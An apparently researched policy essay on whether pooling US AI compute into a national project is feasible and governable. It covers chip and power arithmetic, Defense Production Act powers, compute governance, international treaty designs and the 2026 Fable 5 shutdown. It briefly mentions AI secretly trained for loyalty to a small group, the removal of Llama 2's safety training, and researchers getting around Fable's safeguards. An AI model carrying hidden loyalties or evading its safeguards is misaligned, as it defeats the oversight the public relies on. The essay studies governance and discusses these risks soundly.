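That is the speed of 17 million H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of peak, they would perform 1.2×10^29 FLOP. The calculation is correct, but it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, which the earlier comparisons use, the total would be half as large, or 6×10^28 FLOP.

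Their second route starts with chips instead of money. From Nvidia's sales and the American share of world compute, they projected that the country would have about 27 million H100-equivalents available to pool. They say this would allow a run of about 3×10^29 FLOP, but their other assumptions give a lower figure:

27 million × 2×10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 1.9×10^29 FLOP

The chips would have to run for 160 days or at 64% of peak to reach 3×10^29 FLOP. The error matters little, because Berg and Ho's overall conclusion of a 2×10^29 FLOP run matches the corrected figure.

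The two estimates agree partly because they cover mostly the same chips. Berg and Ho expected US hardware spending to average about $230 billion a year even without the project, so the project would mostly redirect investment that companies were already planning.

An earlier Epoch AI report found that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Reaching that scale by the end of 2027 would be about two years early.

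### Eighteen gigawatts, not seven

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, and add 10% for cooling and other overheads. That comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 38 gigawatts for 27 million. Newer chips use less power for the same work, which cuts the total to about 18.5 gigawatts. They then multiply by 0.4, because the chips would achieve only 40% of their peak speed.

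That last step is a mistake. A chip working at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed still uses a lot of electricity to move data, and the site needs enough power for the moments when all its chips are working hard. Epoch AI's earlier report made no such deduction for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It counted 1.7 kilowatts for each H100, including overheads, and so 27 megawatts for the 16,000 chips that trained the model. The report says that data centres use only about half of their rated power on average, but that average includes many lightly used servers, whereas a training run keeps its chips busy for months.

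OpenAI's data centres provide another check. At the end of 2025 they had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 29 gigawatts. A newer mix of chips could plausibly bring this down to 18.5 gigawatts, but is very unlikely to bring it down to 7.4.

The correction undermines the plan for a single site. The 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 would supply less than half of the cluster, although Berg and Ho thought it could supply all of it. A site that got all 8.8 gigawatts could perform about 9×10^28 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. But in its earlier report, Epoch AI expected the largest campuses to have only 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build.

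The estimate of the run's size can still hold if the chips stay where they are, because chips already in use have power. 18.5 gigawatts is about 4% of average American electricity generation in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI.

The project would then have to connect the sites. Epoch AI's earlier report estimated that links of 4 petabits per second between data centres would be enough for a run of 3×10^29 FLOP. That is the capacity of 10,000 of the 400-gigabit links in China's network plans. The report described this as in line with trends at existing data centres, but it was about companies connecting their own sites. A national project would have to connect sites owned by rival companies, including some that use Google's and Amazon's own chips, which need different software from Nvidia's.

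### What private money has already bought

Since Berg and Ho wrote, private investment has passed the Apollo benchmark. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or 3% of American GDP. Another $244 billion would raise that by about a quarter. Even if every extra dollar bought chips at current prices, the added computing power would equal less than two months of growth at the frontier's recent rate of fivefold a year.

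Much of the money would push up prices. Figures published by Epoch AI in May 2026 showed that GPU-hour prices had already risen by about 30% that year. Its earlier report identified two bottlenecks in making AI chips: specialised memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. A government could pay for more factories, but they wouldn't open in time for a run in 2027.

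The United States probably reached Berg and Ho's projected 27 million H100-equivalents about a year early, without a national project. If the world's stock of about 20 million tripled again in 2026 and the five American hyperscalers kept their 71% share, those companies now own about 43 million, though some of those chips are abroad or not yet installed.

The largest training runs have grown less than fourfold a year. Grok 3, the largest known model when Berg and Ho wrote, took about 4×10^26 FLOP in early 2025. Fourfold annual growth would have taken the largest run to about 3.5×10^27 by September 2026, well above the high estimate of 2×10^27 for that year's runs. Outsiders know little about the newest closed models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But developers evidently had enough chips for larger runs. The table assumes training for 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed; 8-bit arithmetic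 would double the results.

| Chips working on one run | H100-equivalents | Training compute | Compared with a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Blackwell chips, about the number used for GPT-6 Astra | 250,000 | 8.6×10^26 FLOP | 0.9 times |
| Everything OpenAI used in December 2025 | 1.74 million | 6×10^27 FLOP | 6 times |
| Everything the five best-supplied developers used that month | 6.1 million | 2.1×10^28 FLOP | 21 times |
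| Three years of Apollo-scale spending | 17 million | 5.9×10^28 FLOP | 59 times |
| Berg and Ho's national pool | 27 million | 9.3×10^28 FLOP | 93 times |

With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have carried out a run about six times the size of the largest in 2026, but it would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for over three months. A national project would face the same choice, and Berg and Ho's headline figure assumes that it would give every chip to one run. If it gave its largest run a seventh of its chips, roughly the share of OpenAI's 2025 total that Astra's cluster made up, that run would use 1.3×10^28 FLOP. This is still a big jump, but it is 13 times the size of the largest runs of 2026 instead of 93 times.

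### The year gained by consolidation

In a note, Berg and Ho separate the effect of pooling compute from that of adding chips and power. They estimate that pooling would make the largest training run four or five times bigger, if the project kept the usual ratio between its total compute and its largest run. At recent rates of growth, that increase would otherwise take about a year.

More recent figures support them. In December 2025 the five best-supplied developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. The five hyperscalers had about 11 million H100-equivalents running in total, 6.5 times as much as OpenAI. At fivefold annual growth, a 3.5-fold increase takes nine months and a 6.5-fold increase takes 14 months.

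The country can make this gain only once, because after a merger the project's compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips. As the leading developers take a larger share of that supply, they also leave less to pool.

OpenAI's own forecast suggests that the advantage could shrink quickly. Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and its chips are as efficient as Berg and Ho assume for the national pool, OpenAI alone would have about 17 million H100-equivalents by the project's original deadline, the same number that three years of Apollo-scale spending would have bought.

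Epoch AI warns that investment may not keep growing this fast after 2026. If private investors pulled back, public money would make much more difference, because the government could keep chip factories busy instead of bidding for chips that companies already wanted.

### What more chips can't speed up

Developers normally test a new design in smaller runs before a very large one, and they need the results of one run to plan the next. Berg and Ho acknowledge that this could delay a project, and note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. Suppose a project began in early December 2026 and went from 10^27 to 2×10^29 FLOP in two runs, each about 14 times as large as the last. With three months of preparation and 100 days of training for each run, it would finish in late December 2027. This assumes the government had already connected the chips and neither run failed.

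Text could also run short. At the ratio of text to model size used in the first section, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 2,000 trillion tokens, roughly seven times the usable stock of 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates. Merging the developers would add little text, because they have all copied much the same web. Epoch AI's broader estimate, which includes images, video and repeated use of the same material, ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The project could put the extra compute into reinforcement learning instead, but that would weaken the case for one enormous pretraining run.

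The effect on research is harder to predict. Merged teams could share methods they now keep secret and avoid repeating one another's experiments, which might help more than the extra chips. But rivalry gives developers a reason to try unusual ideas, and a single management might back the wrong idea or overlook a team like South Korea's Motif.

A modest slowdown in research would eventually cancel the benefit of pooling. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year when companies compete, but only twofold inside a single project. A project that started with 4.5 times as much compute would lose that advantage in less than four years.

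Poor management could cancel out the time saved by consolidation. Aschenbrenner himself expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he thought it had been at the start of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in funding, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the bomb by at least a year. A similar delay now would roughly equal the time that consolidation could save.

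AI also has a large commercial market, which the atomic bomb never had. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that governments have usually just been customers for technologies with military uses, such as steel, electricity and computing, because nationalising them is costly and unnecessary. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

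Taking chips away from paying users would be expensive. Running 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days provides 65 billion GPU-hours, worth $160 billion to $230 billion at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. The companies need revenue from customers to pay for the next generation of chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a project stopped that income, the government would have to replace it or accept slower growth afterwards.

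### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president already has some power to redirect chips under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the government make companies accept its contracts and fill them before other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The DX priority rating that the commission proposed is part of this system. If the project ordered a million chips with that rating, Nvidia would have to put the order ahead of those from Microsoft or Meta.

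The act also lets the president control how scarce materials are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might take so much compute that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. The companies would stay private, but the result would be close to nationalisation. She adds that the act's text seems to allow this, but that people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

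To use Title I in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. He could easily argue that AI chips are scarce, but would find it harder to show that defence requires one enormous training run.

The act lets the government put its own contracts first, but not seize a power station or a data centre. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so Berg and Ho go too far when they say that the act allows the government to requisition resources for generating energy. A priority order also can't make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more chips. A war over Taiwan, one of the situations most likely to lead to a national project, would probably cut the supply.

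Title III of the act offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, which could help with memory and packaging. But Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the act since the 2020 financial year, only about 5% of one year of Apollo-scale spending. Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortage also need an act of Congress. So the president couldn't finance a project of this size without new legislation.

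Voluntary agreements under Title VII of the Defense Production Act are the closest match to Aschenbrenner's merger. They let companies cooperate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. Trump invoked this part of the act in June 2026 so that arms manufacturers could work together on shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. That agreement took nine months to arrange, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers could use a similar agreement to share compute, but joining would be voluntary.

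The provision for voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the act's other powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress presumably extended them, because Trump used some of them for oil production on 22 October (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

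A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The president could then control the civilian distribution of a material for one year, plus up to 180 days if he told Congress the extension was essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The two-step training programme described above would need that extension. The bill passed its committee 41 to 0 in April 2026 but had no Senate counterpart by August.

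In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Some experts told AP that this would be unprecedented and could lead to legal challenges. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the act allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides.

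By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, according to Lawfare. The dispute was about one company's terms for selling its models. Ordering several companies to hand over most of their computing power would give them much more reason to sue, and a long court case could use up the year that consolidation was supposed to save.

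## Would pooled compute be easier to govern?

A national project would let one authority decide what gets trained on most of a country's AI chips. But a state can also use chips to oversee AI without merging the companies that build it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how a state could do this. Its 19 authors, who came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, disagree about which of the policies it describes would be wise.

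### Why oversight might start with chips

Algorithms and finished models are as easy to copy as data, which makes all three hard to control. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are easier to control for four reasons. Large numbers of them can be detected, because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and use as much electricity as a town. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. And very few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the chipmaker TSMC depends on those machines.

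The largest training runs are now even harder to hide. The 290,000 H100s in a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would draw more than 400 megawatts. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt frontier development. He warns that smuggling could leave too many chips untracked. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips already smuggled into China would be enough for two of these 100-day runs at once if someone could gather them in one place.

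### What a state could see, favour and refuse

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute in governance: knowing who is building what (visibility), choosing who gets compute (allocation), and enforcing the rules.

Billing records and network traffic can help show how a data centre's chips are being used, but not what a model will be able to do. The operator bills by the hour, so it knows who booked the chips, how many and for how long, and can use those figures to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run. Network traffic can help it tell whether a cluster is training a model or running one, since a chatbot exchanges data with users all day, while a training run usually reads files stored on site.

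Private cloud companies keep the same records, so a government can get them by requiring companies to report. The United States did this briefly under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government before a training run of more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, which could help someone design a weapon. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

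The table compares a reporting duty with the two kinds of public control in the earlier cases.

| | Reporting duty on private clouds | Scheduler for sites that others own | State-owned machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the state learns about | All those above the threshold, if companies report honestly | Jobs that users send through the scheduler | Jobs on that machine |
| What it knows beforehand | Whatever the law makes companies report | The chips and time each job needs | The team, purpose and plan in the application |
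| How it can favour safety research | It can't | Move those jobs up the queue | Reserve hours or waive the fee |
| How it can refuse a run | Only with a separate legal power | Decline to find a machine, though the user can go straight to a site | Reject the application or end the job |

A state that owns the computing power can set terms by contract instead of passing a law. Suppose a team asks a public operator for 100,000 chips for 100 days. The operator could supply 10,000 at first, have outside testers examine an early version of the model, and release the rest only if the tests went well. If developers only had to report their training runs, officials would know about the run but would need another law to stop it.

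But a reporting law covers far more frontier development than government supercomputers do, because it can reach every private data centre within the country's jurisdiction. It also costs far less, so it makes more sense for a government that mainly wants to know who is training what.

A government that owns compute has a clearer advantage in deciding who gets to use it. Sastry and colleagues suggest using public compute to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, for example by giving cheap computing time to people who build AI for cyberdefence. Britain's guarantee of supercomputer time for its AI Security Institute is a small example. To produce good safety research, teams also need skilled people and access to the models they want to study.

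In a more drastic form of allocation, a government would control the pace of the whole field by buying most new AI chips at market prices and releasing them gradually through a "compute reserve". Every six months it would review whether safety work was keeping up. If progress looked too fast, it might fill half of each order and keep the other half to rent out for low-risk work.

Holding back half of the chips bought by the four largest American buyers would probably cost more than $100 billion a year at their 2026 spending, and the chips would lose value while idle. Sastry and colleagues also point out that societies rarely let officials set the speed of an entire technology.

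Enforcement could be built into the hardware. Chips might be able to connect only to an approved number of other chips, or might stop working when a digital licence expires. A large training run might need electronic signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. In 2024 these ideas were speculative, and Barnett reports that they still have to move beyond prototypes before they could resist an attack by a state. A public operator has little need for them in its own data centre, where staff can switch the machines off, so they matter more for chips that someone else holds.

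### One Western project or several

A single project would give the state the most control over frontier development. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether that would be good. The paper is from Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI.

With no Western rival to beat, the project's managers would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But Hadshar and Davidson expect the gain to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

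The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A bigger American lead would give the United States time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. By the previous section's estimate, pooling compute might extend that lead by about a year. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, stealing American models or blockading Taiwan. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy and have fewer competing ideas. And it would be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as a race against China.

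China has much less compute to pool than the United States, which weakens one part of this argument. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had about as much compute as OpenAI alone was using, counting the median estimate for smuggled chips. By pooling it, China could still do a larger training run than any in 2026, but it couldn't match an American merger unless it also gained many more chips.

A merger could improve security against theft, because the project would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best specialists could help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large organisation has more staff and buildings, which gives spies more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more to keep models away from ordinary criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason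 to try.

Their main objection is that one project would concentrate power. No other Western organisation would have comparable systems or enough expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else might only get weaker ones. It would also work closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project's AI to seize power, perhaps after secretly training the system to be loyal to them.

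Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because of this last risk.

One reply is that power may concentrate even without a public monopoly. In the first section's illustration, two developers end up with about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. If the realistic alternative to a public monopoly is one or two dominant companies, a public project has the advantage that voters can remove the people who run it, at least while elections still work.

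Supporters could also design the project to spread power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and limiting the project's right to make money or pay for lobbying. They doubt that such rules would last, since a monopoly could drop them without losing customers to rivals.

A more practical reply is that a single project would be easier to pause. It would take one decision, whereas several companies would all have to agree to stop, or a regulator would have to stop them all. Sastry and colleagues add that safety and security might cost less if development were in one place, because every extra frontier developer brings its own risks.

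These replies are good arguments for having a way to stop frontier training, but less convincing arguments for giving that power to one president. Sharing control among several countries would address part of the problem.

### A laboratory modelled on CERN

Some researchers want a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries built CERN together because most of them could not afford its machines alone. Sastry and colleagues note that similar large scientific projects, such as the International Space Station, have brought political rivals together.

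Supporters imagine different kinds of laboratory. One would only offer computing time to researchers. Another would train frontier models. Others would work on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or only on making AI safe. Members could use the models over the internet, or the laboratory could give copies to licensed organisations in each country. Those organisations would need extremely good security to prevent theft.

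Rival countries could join a pooled project in stages, each raising its contribution as the others raised theirs and holding back money if it became worried about safety. The more chips a country committed, the fewer it would have for a secret project.

A frontier laboratory would cost far more than one for safety research. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends as much in about four months as the European Union and its member states might spend on all seven Gigafactories. A CERN for AI would be unlikely to reach the frontier without the United States or its companies, but a group of middle-sized countries could afford a good safety laboratory.

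Sastry and colleagues find no widespread agreement on how a body that pools compute should be governed, and they warn that an oppressive government might gain control of it.

### A treaty with an American majority

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes a much more specific proposal and includes a draft treaty. The proposed project takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. It would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside the project.

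The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan could join later under the name Chinese Taipei, and China could join too.

| Who holds the shares | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
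| All countries in good standing | 10% | Not specified for non-members |
| Later members and companies | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could decide most questions on its own, because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company should build it, would need two-thirds of the votes. In the proposal's summary, they would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The draft treaty leaves out this condition.

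That omission matters because, if companies bought all of the last 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States could then make major decisions alone, with the founders' separate vote as the only check.

Physical control would give the other members more protection. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt each model's weights (its parameters) and divide them among the founders, so that no country could take a complete copy.

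Moving half of the compute abroad would be a huge job. If the project had the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five best-supplied developers used at the end of 2025, about 3 million would have to be outside the United States. If they used as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's sites do, they would need more than 3 gigawatts.

The draft treaty would bar developers from training models with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission. That limit is about the size of the largest runs of 2026, so it would affect leading developers immediately. The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

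By joining, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get first claim on the best chips. Its partners would also have some leverage, since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines. But an American president would have to let foreign leaders switch off data centres in the United States. The proposal's author thinks the United States might well refuse, and suggests that each founding member could instead own some of the GPUs and be able to destroy only its own.

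Smaller countries would join mainly because they fear having no say if America builds AGI alone. Members would receive a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips. Countries that broke the training limit would lose all trade related to AI. But every member would help pay for a project that Washington could usually run by itself. China seems unlikely to accept that while it can train its own models, so the treaty might not end the race that makes a shared project attractive.

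The author still tentatively favours an international project, but is more hesitant than when he first wrote the proposal. This is partly because AI may improve itself less explosively than he once feared, and partly because companies may solve more of the safety problem for commercial reasons.

### Fewer chips each year

Any system based on counting chips becomes weaker as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate.

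The table starts with a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. It shows how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model two years from now, and how many H100s could finish the training in 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Training compute after two years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5×10^26 FLOP | 72,000 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 |
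| Fiftyfold | 4×10^23 FLOP | 120 |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8×10^23 FLOP | 80 |

On Epoch AI's best guess, by the end of 2028 about half of the Isambard-AI supercomputer could train a model as good as today's best. At the higher rates of progress, a small company could do it with a few racks of chips.

These rates may overstate what a small cluster could do. Some of the measured gain comes from methods that help more in larger runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Much of the rest probably comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models, so a small developer may depend on a larger one to train those models first.

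Sastry and colleagues reply that the most advanced models also keep improving. As long as larger training runs produce better models, the few developers with the most chips will reach new abilities first, and officials can watch them. This is a good answer, but a temporary one, because if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, controlling compute gives the world only a couple of years to prepare before many other developers can reach it.

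Training compute is also a less complete indicator of a model's danger than it used to be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time per question, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Adapting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

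A government could instead watch for finished models that use large amounts of computation. But *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that better methods will make thresholds for this use less effective in the same way. A model that took 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a handful, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett therefore thinks governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards, they would have to monitor even small clusters, and no one could prove that a developer had deleted every copy.

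### Many sites and few public chips

Developers may also learn to split a large run among many small clusters. The Chinese tests across 2,000 kilometres suggest this may be possible, although a frontier model would still need many fast links, which investigators might notice. The methods that would let a state combine its scattered data centres into a national network like China's could also help a developer hide a forbidden run across several sites.

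Barnett proposes limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He also wants governments to discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. This last proposal is probably the best safety argument for pooled compute, because a university that rents chips in a large data centre can do the same research as one that owns them, and inspectors have fewer places to visit. The data centre's owner could be a private company, as in India's rental scheme, if it had to keep records and show them to the authorities.

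Governments own too little computing power to govern the industry through ownership alone. Britain's AI Research Resource, Germany's JUPITER and all the chips South Korea had secured by November 2026 total less than 90,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of what OpenAI was using a year earlier. A state could impose excellent safety rules on those machines without affecting any frontier developer.

A state that owns compute also has an interest in keeping its machines busy, helping national companies succeed and earning a return on public money. Britain and India, for example, may end up owning shares in companies that use their subsidised compute. An official who refuses permission for a risky model could be blocking a project that colleagues chose, paid for and hope to profit from.

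Private cloud companies have a similar conflict, because they earn money by approving customers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators should decide who qualifies for large amounts of compute and leave the companies to enforce the decision. Public operators could follow the same rule, with the final say going to a separate safety body that has no targets for chip use or investment returns.

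### Nineteen days without Fable

In June and July 2026 the American government showed that it could control the release of frontier models without owning the chips they ran on. It began with a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design it (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. The order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

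Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later. It was a public version, with extra safeguards, of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way around some of the safeguards.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop providing both models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

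Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported its view.

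The legal basis was also uncertain. In its letter, the department relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to an expert cited by Reuters, it had never used before. Export rules generally don't cover remote access, which is how customers use Claude. Anthropic complied anyway because the department had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days away. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

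OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as officials had asked. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

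The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. The description is fair, because a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best products overnight would find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. The government completed its framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

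Most of the criticism was about how the government used its power, and some critics accepted that it needs such a power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* asks Congress for a clear public process. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting for security reasons or to punish the company.

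Public ownership of the servers would not have solved this problem. Officials could have cut off Fable just as quickly, and Anthropic might have had weaker grounds to object. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about concentrated power looks stronger after these events, because published criteria and independent courts would have protected the company better than a change in who owned the servers.

Ownership or close monitoring of compute could have helped at an earlier stage. The June order dealt with two finished models, and published accounts mention no limit on training the next one. A developer can also use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. Release controls work only if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, as Anthropic did. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of the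 weights once it publishes them. The Commerce Department cannot then take the model offline by sending the company a letter.
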